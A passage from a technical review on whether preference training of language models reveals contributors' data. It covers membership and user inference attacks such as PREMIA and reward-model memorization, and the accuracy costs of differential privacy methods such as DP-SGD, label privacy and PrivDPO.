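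However, few contributors were detectable with any confidence. With the threshold set for a 5% false positive rate, the best method in each collection detected between 9% and 15% of them. The later work mainly adds a sound way to set the threshold. Much larger models remain untested.

The figures are higher for the related question of whether the training data included information about a person. In *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, Zhu and Yang (2026) gave language models a name and a few clues, then questioned them using techniques from police interviewing. They trained a classifier on how similar the answers were to each other. Using only generated text, it reached an AUROC of up to 0.97. But such information may come from a newspaper or an employer's website, so detecting it doesn't show that the person contributed anything.

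### From a good score to a reliable accusation

The Enron attack had an AUROC of 88%, but it caught only 4.4% of contributors at a false positive rate of 1%. If the scores of contributors and non-contributors had followed bell curves of equal width, an attack with the same AUROC would have caught about 25%. At least one non-contributor must have scored higher than nearly all the contributors.

Suppose an attacker tests 100,000 candidates, of whom one in 1,000 contributed. On average, the attack flags 4.4 of the 100 contributors and 999 of the 99,900 others, so only about 0.4% of the people it flags contributed.

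The odds that an accusation is correct equal the odds before the test multiplied by the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate. That ratio is 4.4 for the Enron attack. The attack by Ilić and colleagues on the fully fine-tuned Llama-2 caught 98.1% of training passages at a false positive rate of 0.1%, a ratio of 981. Even so, if one passage in 1,000 had been in the training data, only about half of the attack's accusations would be correct.

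For the former colleague, if exactly one of the five acquaintances contributed, the odds for each are 1 to 4 before the test. A flag from the Enron attack would raise a person's odds to 1.1 to 1, so an accusation would be right 52% of the time. But the attack would flag the real contributor in only 4.4% of such cases, and would usually flag nobody.

An attacker also needs evidence for the false positive rate. Liu and colleagues rank a candidate against a group of known non-contributors and report

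(1 + the number of them who score at least as high) / (1 + the size of the group).

For three of their four collections the group had 59 members, so even a candidate who beat all of them would get 1/60, or 1.7%. Supporting a claim of 0.1% would take 999 known non-contributors, who must also resemble the candidate in every way that affects the score. Accounts opened after the model was trained cannot have contributed, but they may discuss newer topics, which would bring back the problem with cutoff dates.

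### When the recommendations change

An attacker who can watch a system over time may not need probabilities or a separate comparison model. *You Might Also Like* (Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues, 2011) demonstrated this for online recommendations. Many shops show next to each product a list of others that the same customers bought. These lists are public and change as people buy things.

Suppose a woman's public reviews show that she owns a Basque cookbook, a cello repair manual and a guide to alpine mosses. On Tuesday, a book about living with epilepsy ranks higher than it did on Monday in the lists of related books shown next to all three. Very few customers own all three, so she has probably just bought the epilepsy book. Monday's lists serve as the comparison model.

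Calandrino and colleagues tested such inferences on data from Amazon, the music site Last.fm, the book site LibraryThing and the recommendation site Hunch. They also described a more active attack on systems that recommend to each user what the most similar users like. The attacker opens several fake accounts and fills them with the target's known purchases. Each fake account's most similar users are then the other fakes and the target, so any new product recommended to the fakes probably comes from the target's history.

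The method works best for obscure products, since one more purchase barely changes the list shown next to a bestseller. In principle, an attacker could similarly compare an assistant's answers before and after each update. One customer's data would probably change a widely used assistant's answers by less than they already vary between requests. But if a small company retrains its assistant on a few dozen customers, there is much less other data to mask each customer's contribution.

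## Does training on preference comparisons reveal which ones were used?

In preference training, a person may contribute only a choice between two responses. Training on that choice makes the chosen response more likely relative to the other, so an attacker who has both responses can look for this change.

### A score for a whole comparison

Feng and colleagues built an attack on this idea, called PREMIA. It divides each response's probability under the trained policy π by its probability under a comparison model π_ref. Training should raise this ratio for the preferred response a and lower it for the rejected response b, so the score for the whole comparison is the difference

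Δρ = π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) − π(b|x)/π_ref(b|x).

The attacker flags the comparison as training data if Δρ is above some threshold. Suppose the policy makes the preferred condolence note 3 times as likely as the comparison model does, and the rejected one 0.2 times as likely. Then Δρ is 3 − 0.2 = 2.8. For an unused comparison with ratios of 1.3 and 0.9, Δρ is 0.4.

The score has a weakness, because DPO often makes both responses less likely. If the ratios for a and b fall to 0.1 and 0.001, Δρ is about 0.1, lower than for the unused comparison, even though the odds of a against b have risen 100-fold. Subtracting the logarithms of the ratios avoids this problem, giving 4.6 for the training comparison and 0.37 for the unused one.

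### Why DPO might leak more than PPO

Feng and colleagues use the difference between training directly on the comparisons and training through a reward model to bound how far each method falls short of the best achievable reward. The bounds use three errors: ε_r in the estimated rewards, ε_x from having only a sample of prompts, and ε_y from having only a sample of responses.

| | Shortfall on the training comparisons | Shortfall on new data |
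|---|---|---|
| DPO | at most 2ε_r | at most 2ε_r + 2ε_x + 2ε_y |
| PPO | at most 2ε_r + 2ε_y | at most 2ε_r + 2ε_x |

DPO has a smaller upper bound on its error than PPO on the training comparisons and a larger one on new data, which is the pattern of overfitting. But a method with a larger upper bound does not necessarily make larger errors. (The paper's main text misprints PPO's bound on the training comparisons as 2ε_x, but its proof gives 2ε_y.)

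To get from overfitting to membership, Feng and colleagues write the chance that a record was in the training data as the average of σ(s), with

s = (τ − ℓ)/T.

Here ℓ is the model's loss on the record, τ is a threshold based on the losses of models that did not train on it, and T reflects the randomness of training. τ differs between records because some records are easy to predict without training on them. If τ were the same for every record, a lower loss would always be stronger evidence of membership, and DPO would leak at least as much as PPO.

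A more general theorem drops this assumption and gives a lower limit on s for any method that overfits:

s ≥ log[1 − (1 − 1/(nα))^n] − ℓ/T,

where n is the number of training records and a smaller α means more overfitting. The right side is the logarithm of a probability minus a loss that cannot be negative, so it is never above zero. At s = 0 the chance of membership is 50%, which is what the attacker assumed before seeing the model. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that an overfitted model leaks anything.

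The argument also assumes that both methods find the exact optimum and that β is zero, which removes the penalty for drifting from the reference model. DPO's formula for the reward multiplies everything by β, so setting it to zero is a large simplification. The theory gives a reason to expect a difference between DPO and PPO, but the evidence for that difference comes from the experiments.

### What the experiments found

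Feng and colleagues used two datasets. One pairs answers to questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and counts the answer with more votes as preferred. The other consists of film reviews from IMDb, where the preferred text is the one with positive sentiment. They trained adapters for models ranging from GPT-2 to Mistral-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. The AUROC for whole comparisons was:

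| Model | Stack Exchange, DPO | Stack Exchange, PPO | Film reviews, DPO | Film reviews, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest version | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

The attack worked much better when it used both responses. For Mistral-7B on Stack Exchange, it reached only 0.80 with the preferred response alone and 0.76 with the rejected one alone. PPO's low figures don't mean that it had learned less, since the reward model gave the PPO version of Mistral-7B an average score of −0.77, compared with −1.04 for the DPO version and −1.95 for the model before either kind of training.

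The model trained on film reviews revealed little about which comparisons were used because the task was easy. With DPO, Mistral-7B picked the preferred review more than 90% of the time after a fifth of one pass through the data. Once a model has learned a simple rule that predicts the choices, memorizing individual comparisons does little to reduce its training loss. By the same logic, the data of a customer who always prefers the shorter answer would be harder to detect than that of a customer whose choices follow no obvious rule, although nobody has tested this on real customers.

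Some details of the experiment favored the attacker. The DPO runs made three passes through the data, whereas one is more usual for reward models. The main comparison model had also been trained on the same preferred answers, which an outsider could not normally arrange. This second advantage mattered little. With the original public version of Mistral-7B as the comparison model, the AUROC for preferred answers was 0.77 instead of 0.80. When the comparison model was an OpenLLaMA of the other size, the AUROC for whole comparisons was still 0.86 to 0.88.

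A later experiment found a leak after much lighter training. In *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, Yang, Liu and Li (2026) took 1,000 comparisons from a dataset of human judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model with DPO for only 100 steps, at one-hundredth of Feng and colleagues' learning rate. A version of PREMIA that uses logarithms and averages over the words of each response distinguished the comparisons used in those steps from the rest of the 1,000 with an AUROC of 0.80.

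The model had hardly learned to predict preferences in general, getting 61% of new helpfulness comparisons and 44% of new harmlessness ones right. The estimate is rough, because there were at most 100 training comparisons to identify in each run, and results varied across the three runs with a standard deviation of 0.06. But it shows that a model can predict people's preferences poorly and still reveal which of their choices it was trained on.

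Yang and colleagues also tried adding made-up comparisons that reward the model for withholding private identifiers. Overall AUROC fell to about 0.6. But even when they added the most made-up comparisons, AUROC stayed at about 0.81 for the human comparisons alone, so the average fell largely because the made-up ones were hard to detect.

### Guessing the choice

PREMIA requires the prompt, both responses and the person's choice. The customer could use it to check whether a company had trained on their clicks. Someone with access to a public dataset such as PRISM could also use it. The former colleague could not, because they have never seen the comparisons.

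An attacker who knows the prompt and both responses might instead want to find out which one the person chose. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tests an attacker who picks the response whose log-probability rose more (or fell less) between the original model and the trained one. One response is often plainly better, so many of these guesses would be right without any leak. The paper therefore subtracts what the model could have learned from other comparisons. For example, if training raises the attacker's accuracy from 50% to 65% on new comparisons and from 50% to 75% on training comparisons, the extra advantage from memorization is 10 percentage points.

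After ordinary DPO, this advantage was between 7.4 and 9.8 points on three standard datasets. Jiang and colleagues describe their attack as a sanity check rather than the strongest possible one, so the true leak could be larger. The loss of privacy is minor for a single choice about the tone of a note, but it would matter more if the two responses took opposite sides on abortion.

### Many comparisons from one person

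Neither Feng and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues tested whether an attacker could identify a contributor. The Stack Exchange labels combine the votes of many people, and the film labels follow a sentiment rule. A personalized assistant might have hundreds of comparisons from one customer, and even a very weak attack might work if the attacker could pool them.

The following calculation is idealized. Suppose the scores of used and unused comparisons follow bell curves with the same standard deviation s, whose averages differ by d. The difference between a random used score and a random unused one then has an average of d and a standard deviation of √2·s. It is positive with probability Φ(d/(√2·s)), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and this probability is the AUROC. Averaging m independent scores leaves d unchanged and divides s by √m, so

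AUROC_m = Φ(√m · Φ⁻¹(AUROC_1)).

| AUROC for one comparison | For 10 | For 67 | For 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

The 67 is the median number of comparisons per person in the Community Alignment sample. If the formula held, DPO would expose nearly anyone whose comparisons the attacker had, and PPO, at 0.52, would offer much less protection than it seems to.

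Real scores are unlikely to be independent, because one person's comparisons resemble each other. Somebody with odd tastes may get unusual scores on all of them, whether or not the model trained on them. If every pair of scores has correlation c, m comparisons provide only as much information as m/(1 + (m − 1)c) independent ones. With c at 0.05, 100 comparisons are equivalent to about 17 independent ones. Combining them raises an AUROC of 0.52 for a single comparison to only 0.58, and adding more comparisons can't raise it above 0.59. The similarity could also help the attacker, since similar choices push the model in the same direction and might each leave a stronger trace.

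A value as close to chance as 0.52 is also too uncertain to extrapolate from. In a test with 1,000 used and 1,000 unused comparisons, sampling error alone would give a 95% range of about 0.495 to 0.545. For 100 pooled comparisons, the formula turns these limits into 0.45 and 0.87, so the attack could be useless or quite good.

All 14 PPO results for whole comparisons were slightly above 0.5, between 0.512 and 0.549, which suggests they may not be due to luck. But the models shared the same two datasets, so a small difference between the training and held-out comparisons would shift every result in the same direction. Pooling would amplify that difference too. To settle the question, researchers would have to train on some people's comparisons, leave out other people's, and test whether the attack can tell which people were included.

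### Traces in the model's own answers

PPO's near-chance results are also limited because PREMIA measures changes in the probabilities of the two compared responses, while PPO trains the policy on new responses. The trace may therefore be in what the policy now writes. *Leaky Students* (2026) found such a trace in a related kind of training, in which a model learns from its own outputs with guidance based on a reference answer. Attacks on the model's new answers detected training data that scores for the fixed reference answers could miss, and the leak remained detectable from text alone.

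*Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit for models that learn from answers a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. The auditor has the model's weights from before and after this training. For each problem suspected of being used in training, the auditor samples several answers from both versions, then measures how much the success rate changed and how far the distribution of answers shifted.

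The audit had an AUROC of about 0.8 on mathematics problems. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it identified roughly ten times as many training problems as attacks based on the probability of a fixed text did. These figures assume that the auditor has labeled examples from the same kind of data to calibrate the test. With well-chosen public data instead, AUROC could still exceed 0.7.

Detection was harder for problems that the original model already solved reliably because of how training weights the answers. In GRPO, one of the algorithms tested, the model writes a group of answers to each problem. The algorithm calculates each answer's weight by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are right, each right one gets a weight of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right,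 every weight is zero, so the problem causes almost no change in the model that an auditor could find.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues note that the audit doesn't directly extend to subjective preferences, because no program can check whether a condolence note suits someone's taste. An attacker with a copy of the reward model might use its scores instead and look for prompts on which the policy's responses have improved by an unusual amount. That would reveal which prompts PPO had used, which may differ from those in the preference comparisons.

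### Text that the policy repeats

A policy might also reproduce a contributor's text, which would make the leak visible to an attacker who had never seen the comparisons. Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, using 6,554 short programs written by a language model, some with made-up file paths that included people's names. They gave each policy the start of a training example and counted the example as memorized if the policy's continuation nearly matched the original and the continuation from a model without this training did not.

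| How the policy learned from the examples | Programs memorized | File paths with names memorized |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on them directly | 17.6% | 50% |
| Through a reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.9% | 0% |
| IPO, a close relative of DPO | 18–20% | 0.6% |

These results support the idea that a reward model passes on little of the text it trained on. The comparison with IPO is harder to interpret, because the researchers used different base models for it, and IPO hardly reproduced the file paths.

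Reinforcement learning also did not reliably erase what a policy had memorized earlier. A model that had memorized 319 programs during ordinary fine-tuning still had 43% to 47% of them memorized after reinforcement learning. Developers often fine-tune on the preferred responses before they use the comparisons, as Feng and colleagues did, so the policy can memorize text from a comparison at that stage even if it memorizes nothing more during PPO.

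Prompts are a separate risk, because a customer may have written them. Pappu and colleagues found that fewer than 0.5% of the prompts used in reinforcement learning were memorized after 70 passes. However, Barbero and colleagues got a model trained with PPO on reasoning problems to reproduce some of its training questions word for word. Training had raised the probability of some questions from about 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, although PPO rewards the model for its answers, not for predicting the questions. Without the same measurement on similar questions outside the training set, it is hard to say how much of the increase is memorization rather than a general shift toward such questions.

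Barbero and colleagues also showed that extracted data can be useful for training. A new model trained on about 930,000 examples generated by OLMo 2 came close to one trained on the original fine-tuning data on most benchmarks. A competitor that trains on another company's outputs may therefore inherit traces of that company's contributors. The large-scale search covered OLMo 2's fine-tuning examples, but not the 378,000 preference comparisons that the model later trained on with DPO.

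### Reward models and personal models

The attacks so far have targeted policies. A reward model fits the comparisons directly, so the near-chance results on PPO don't show what an attacker could learn from a released or leaked reward model. No published study appears to have tested user inference on a reward model or a personalized preference model. Zhan and Moore's test on surgeons' vectors came closest, but their attack only had to distinguish vectors used in training from synthetic ones.

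There is good evidence that reward models memorize. *Command A* (2025), the AI company Cohere's report on its language model, describes reward models as prone to "high memorisation" and reports that their performance collapsed during a second training pass over the same data. Pappu and colleagues found that reward models trained on their file-path examples clearly separated preferred examples from rejected ones, while a reward model without that training did not. But every preferred example contained one of 100 made-up paths, so the reward models could have learned to recognize those paths without memorizing any particular example.

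*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) has the most direct measurement. It trained 1-billion-parameter reward models on different subsets of human comparisons, including 57,900 from PRISM. For each comparison, it calculated counterfactual memorization, which is how often models trained on that comparison ranked its two responses correctly, minus how often models not trained on it did.

Suppose an attacker flags a comparison as training data whenever the reward model ranks it correctly. The true positive rate is then the model's accuracy on the comparison when it was in the training data, and the false positive rate is the accuracy when it wasn't. Counterfactual memorization is the difference between the two rates. The attack is nearly useless if the rates are 95% and 90%, but it works well if they are 95% and 20%.

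The models ranked nearly all comparisons correctly more often when they had trained on them, but the difference was rarely large because they usually ranked the comparisons correctly without that training. The difference can be large only where a model would otherwise fail, which is mostly where a person's choice is unexpected. People who often disagree with the majority are therefore likely to be the most exposed. An attacker who saw the models' scores could probably do better than this simple test, which uses only which response ranked higher.

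The same reasoning gives a rough estimate for a personalized model. In the Community Alignment experiments, LoRe reproduced 99.5% of the choices it was trained on and 61% of new ones. An attacker who had the model and flagged every choice it got right would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.69. The attacker might instead have ten choices by the same person, either all used in training or all unused. Assuming the model's errors are independent, it would get all ten right about 95% of the time if they were used and 0.7% of the time if they were not.

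Nobody has run this attack, and the attacker would need the exact comparisons. Even then, if LoRe stored the memorized choices mainly in the features that everyone shares, the attacker could learn that a person's comparisons were in the training data without learning which stored vector belonged to that person.

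## What does differential privacy protect, and at what cost?

Membership inference and user inference both rely on a difference between a model trained on somebody's data and a model trained without it. Differential privacy limits this difference during training. The developer adds randomness, so the same data could produce many different models, and adds enough that including or removing one unit of data barely changes how likely each model is.

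Let M be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one unit. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set O of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

The privacy budget ε sets how much the probabilities may differ, and δ is a small allowance for results that break this limit.

### What the guarantee rules out

Let O be the set of models that would lead an attacker to say that a certain person contributed. If D contains the person's data and D′ doesn't, the probability on the left is the attack's true positive rate and the one on the right is its false positive rate. The true positive rate therefore can't exceed e^ε times the false positive rate, plus δ. This bound holds for every attack, including those nobody has invented yet, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power and knows all the other data.

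Swapping D and D′ gives a similar limit on how rarely the attack can miss a contributor. Ignoring δ, the two limits together cap the AUROC at e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is σ(ε). (The best permitted curve of true positives against false positives is two straight lines that meet at a false positive rate of 1/(1 + e^ε), and the area under them is σ(ε).)

| ε | Most an attack can multiply the odds | Highest true positive rate at 1% false positives | Highest AUROC |
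|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6% | 0.62 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 20 | 20% | 0.95 |
| 8 | 2,981 | over 99.9% | over 0.999 |

Suppose the former colleague thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular acquaintance contributed. If the developer trained the model at ε = 1, the best possible attack could raise this estimate to 40%. At ε = 8, the attack could raise it to 99.9%. Actual attackers usually do much worse because they know less than the definition assumes, but ε = 8 does not guarantee this.

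The choice of δ matters too, because a procedure that picked one of n records at random and published it in full would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. The usual training methods don't fail in this way, but δ should still be well below 1/n.

The guarantee holds for anything computed from a private model, as long as nobody goes back to the data. Each further use of the same data weakens the guarantee, and in the simplest accounting the ε values of all the uses are added together.

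### Clipping and coin tosses

The standard way to train a neural network privately is DP-SGD, a noisy version of ordinary gradient training. At each step, every example produces a gradient, which describes how that example would change the model's parameters. DP-SGD shortens any gradient longer than a limit C, which caps the effect of any one example. It then sums the gradients and adds random noise in proportion to C to hide the effect that remains.

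Ana's and Ben's first pushes in the earlier example were (1.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5), each about 1.58 long. With C at 1, they shrink to (0.95, 0.32) and (−0.32, 0.95), which add up to (0.63, 1.26). If the noise is typically about 2 in each direction, it is larger than this total. With 10,000 customers who mostly agree, the total would be in the thousands and the same noise would hardly matter. DP-SGD therefore works well only when many customers contribute to the total.

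Randomized response adds noise before the developer sees the data. Each person's device reports the true choice with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 0.731 at ε = 1, and the opposite choice otherwise. The two probabilities differ by a factor of exactly e^ε, so the method satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0.

Suppose 700 of 1,000 customers prefer shorter answers. About 592 devices will report this preference, because some devices flip the response. The developer knows how often this happens, so it can work back to an estimate of 700, but the typical error rises from 1.4 to 3.4 percentage points. Restoring the original accuracy would require more than five times as many customers.

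### One choice, or everything a person chose

A privacy guarantee for each choice does little to protect a person who makes many. If a customer reports 100 choices at ε = 1 each, the guarantee for all of them together is ε = 100, which allows the probability of a set of reports to differ between two customers by a factor of up to e^100, a 44-digit number. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether 100 reports came from Ana or from somebody who would have chosen the opposite every time. About 73 of the reports will match Ana's true choices if they are hers, and about 27 will if they are not, so the attacker will almost never be wrong.

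The developer could cap each customer's total ε at 1 by splitting it evenly across their choices. Each choice then gets ε = 0.01, and the device reports the truth with probability 0.5025, almost a coin toss. The developer would need about 8,500 times as many choices to estimate the average customer's taste as accurately as before.

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, work out what even splitting does to a reward model. With n people, m choices each and d features, the error in the learned weights grows in proportion to

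d√m / (ε√n).

Collecting 100 choices per person instead of one makes the error ten times larger, although the developer has 100 times as much data. The increase comes from even splitting, not from privacy itself. Zhang and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the error of any private method, d/√(nm) + √d/(εn√m), which falls as people contribute more choices.

DP-SGD has the same problem if it clips each record's gradient separately. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*, a survey (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026), gives the general formula for converting a per-record guarantee into a per-person one. For someone with k records, ε becomes kε, and δ is multiplied by 1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε). With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 per record, the new δ exceeds 1 for anyone with 13 or more records, so the conversion guarantees them nothing. A developer can avoid this by combining the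 gradients from all of a person's records into one before clipping.

### Where private generative models stand

At its release, Google's one-billion-parameter VaultGemma (2025) was the largest open language model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Its guarantee is strong, with ε at most 2 and δ around one in ten billion, but it applies to individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words, so someone whose writing fills a thousand sequences gets far less protection. Google said the model performs about as well as models trained without differential privacy five years earlier.

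Protecting all of a person's data is more practical in fine-tuning than in training from scratch, because fine-tuning needs less data. *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (2024) compared two ways of doing this for language-model adapters. One limits how many records each person contributes, then applies the general conversion from record-level to person-level privacy. The other clips each person's combined contribution to a model update. Lin and colleagues note that Google trains production models for its Gboard keyboard with per-device clipping and limits on how often a device takes part.

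### Hiding only the choice

Preference comparisons allow a narrower kind of protection, called label privacy. If the prompt and both responses are public, the developer needs to hide only which response the person chose, so D and D′ contain the same text and differ only in the choices.

Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2024), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, calculated what label privacy costs for a reward model that weighs d known features. Without privacy, the error in the weights shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where n is the number of comparisons. The extra error depends on whom people have to trust:

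| Who adds the noise | Extra error, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Each person, before the developer sees the choice (local) | √(d/n) / (e^ε − 1) |
| The developer, who sees the true choices (central) | a power of d, divided by εn |

With 100 times as many comparisons, the ordinary error falls tenfold. The extra error from privacy falls tenfold under local privacy but a hundredfold under central privacy, so a large company that its customers trust can keep labels private with almost no loss of accuracy. Under local privacy, the extra error stays in the same proportion to the ordinary error however much data the company collects, but a thief who steals the company's records gets only randomized choices. Chowdhury and colleagues checked these rates only on synthetic data.

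PrivDPO, which Jiang and colleagues published in August 2026, brings local-style noise to DPO. Reversing a choice in DPO changes the training update along just one direction, and the prompt and responses alone determine that direction. Noise anywhere else would be wasted. Let ψ, between 0 and 1, be how strongly ordinary DPO would push the model toward the chosen response. PrivDPO replaces it with

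- ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε)
- ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1), otherwise.

At ε = 1 and ψ = 0.5, the strength is 1.08 with probability 0.731 and −1.08 with probability 0.269. The average is still 0.5, so the model moves the right way in the long run. If the person had chosen the other response, the same two updates would have been possible with their probabilities swapped. Seeing the update can therefore multiply someone's odds of correctly guessing the person's choice by at most e^ε.

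Jiang and colleagues tested PrivDPO on three alignment datasets, with models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. It consistently did better than existing private methods, and they report no notable loss of quality. But the privacy guarantee covers one choice and one pass through the data, so for a customer who makes 100 choices it weakens to 100ε.

AUP-RLHF, Zhang and colleagues' own method, protects all of a person's choices together. At each training step, it averages the model updates computed from each person's choices, giving one average per person. If people broadly agree, these averages are close together, and they get closer as each person makes more choices. The method checks that most of the averages are close, drops the people whose averages are far from the rest, and adds noise in proportion to the remaining spread. This can require much less noise than clipping each person's contribution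 at a fixed limit.

They tested AUP-RLHF on summaries of Reddit posts, with 1,800 users and 50 comparisons per user. GPT-4 compared the trained model's summaries with those of the same model before preference training. At ε = 3, the trained 2-billion-parameter model won only 39% of the time, so private training had made it worse. At ε = 8, it won 63%. The other user-level methods did worse, and all of them won less than 50% of the time at ε = 3. With 50 comparisons per user, AUP-RLHF needed less than half as much noise as per-person clipping at ε = 3, but about the same amount at ε = 1.

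### What label privacy leaves exposed

Chowdhury et al., Zhang et al. and Jiang et al. all assume that the prompts are public. This is reasonable when a company pays annotators to judge responses to standard prompts, but wrong when customers write their own. Jiang et al. state that their method is insufficient if the text itself is sensitive.

Cho and Sun (2026) illustrate the problem with an invented prompt in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*. A 35-year-old software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area, who has had early-onset Parkinson's disease for two years, asks about switching medication. The prompt contains no name, but very few people fit the description, so hiding which answer the engineer preferred would not conceal their identity.

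For customers who write their own prompts, label privacy therefore protects the part of the record least likely to identify them. A budget of ε = 1 gives very different guarantees when it covers only the choice and when it covers the whole comparison, and Lin and colleagues warn against comparing the two budgets.

A developer can also lose label privacy by accident. Developers often fine-tune a model on the preferred responses before running DPO. Without privacy protection, this step can reveal which responses people chose, and adding noise during DPO won't undo that.

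### Hiding the whole comparison

In *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Inan and colleagues (2023) introduced the first private version of the full reinforcement-learning pipeline, which protects complete records. They split the data into separate parts for fine-tuning, the reward model and PPO, and added noise to the training at every stage. Because each record appears in only one part, the privacy loss doesn't accumulate across stages. The guarantee assumes that each person contributes a single record, so it is weaker for people who contribute several.

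Wu and colleagues tried two tasks. In one, the model learned to write positive film reviews, with an existing sentiment classifier supplying the reward. In the other, it learned to write summaries that people prefer, using human comparisons. The average rewards for GPT-2 Large were:

| Task | Before training | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | −0.24 | 0.71 | 1.91 | 3.20 | 3.38 | 3.32 |
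| Preferred summaries | −0.06 | 0.40 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 0.93 | 1.49 |

Privacy barely lowered scores on film reviews at ε = 4, but it lowered them considerably on summaries at every privacy budget. One likely reason is that "be positive" is a simple rule that nearly every example supports, whereas human preferences about summaries are subtler and less consistent. Scores fell even more for the two smaller GPT-2 models, with the medium one reaching at most 0.92 on summaries, compared with 1.76 without privacy. GPT-2 Large did worse on summaries at ε = 8 than at ε = 2, which Wu and colleagues attribute to limited tuning, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

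In *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025) later tried to recover the lost quality by replacing DP-SGD with DP-AdamW, a noisy version of an optimizer that developers commonly use for language models. With DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at ε = 3, the reward rose from 1.69 to 1.88, slightly above the 1.87 they measured without privacy. But the same method scored lower at ε = 1 (1.49) than at ε = 0 (1.60), where the model can't learn anything from the data, and the paper describes two different ways of calculating the privacy budget. The result is therefore weak evidence that privacy barely reduces quality at ε = 3.

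Cho and Sun argue that the noise should be added when training a reward model, not the policy. When a response is very improbable, a small change in the policy's parameters can greatly change the logarithm of its probability, so the gradient from a single comparison has no fixed limit in DPO and clipping often distorts it. A reward model that only weighs fixed features has gradients with a known maximum size, and clipping at that size doesn't distort them. Cho and Sun therefore train only the reward model privately. The unmodified policy then writes several responses to each prompt, and the reward model picks the best. This step doesn't access the comparisons again, so it uses no extra privacy budget.

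In a simulation with 1,000 comparisons, ε = 1 and a strong penalty for drifting from the original policy, Cho and Sun's method fell short of the best possible policy by 0.024. Private DPO fell short by 0.270, nearly five times the original policy's shortfall. But with a weak penalty and only 100 comparisons, private DPO did better, falling short by 0.176 compared with 0.323 for their method. On human comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, Cho and Sun report better results than earlier private methods at every budget they tried. Their guarantee holds only if neither the features nor the original policy was trained on the same private data.

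### Training on invented comparisons

A developer can also train the policy on artificial comparisons instead of real ones. Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, group the real comparisons into about five clusters and train a small reward model on each, adding noise at every stage. A language model then writes five responses to each of many public prompts. For each prompt, the method picks a cluster at random, with larger clusters more likely, and that cluster's reward model selects the best and worst responses. The developer can reuse the resulting comparisons for any model and any training method without spending more of the privacy budget.

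For the comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, Gao and Yang trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model and had GPT-4o compare its answers with the preferred responses in the test data. At ε = 2, the model trained on artificial comparisons won 56% of the time. Private training on the real comparisons gave a win rate of 37%, and training on them without privacy gave only 39%. Much of this gain probably comes from the stronger model that wrote the artificial responses. But artificial data still did better than private training on real data in control experiments that used the same prompts or the same model to write the responses.

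Gao and Yang also ran Feng and colleagues' attack on whole comparisons against three models, each trained with DPO on a collection of assistant conversations:

| Training data | AUROC at ε = 4 | AUROC without noise |
|---|---|---|
| Real comparisons | 0.62–0.70 | 0.65–0.74 |
| Artificial comparisons | about 0.51 | 0.50–0.51 |

Noise at ε = 4 reduced the leak from real comparisons only modestly, which the definition allows, since its limit at that budget is 0.98. The artificial data gave almost complete protection against this attack even without noise, because the policy never trained on the real text. The noise still limits other attacks, such as one on the clusters' reward models.

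### Why personalization conflicts with privacy

Almost all of these methods produce one model for everybody. A personalized model has to differ depending on who uses it, but differential privacy for a whole person requires the model to be nearly the same regardless of what that person's data contain.

Suppose a company wants to learn only whether Ana prefers short answers or long ones, and protects everything she has contributed at ε = 1. Working out her preference is now an attack on her data, so the limits on attacks apply to the company's own assistant. If both preferences are equally likely, the assistant can be right at most 73% of the time, even if Ana has made thousands of choices. With k equally likely types of customer, the highest possible accuracy is

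e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1).

For the 100 types in the earlier example of brevity and formality, that is 2.7% at ε = 1 and 97% at ε = 8, where the guarantee offers little protection.

Adding more customers does not help, because the noise in Ana's own vector can't be averaged out over many people as it can in a shared model. Lin and colleagues make the same point about agents that serve a single user. If the unit of protection is the user's entire history, removing that history also removes what the agent was supposed to learn.

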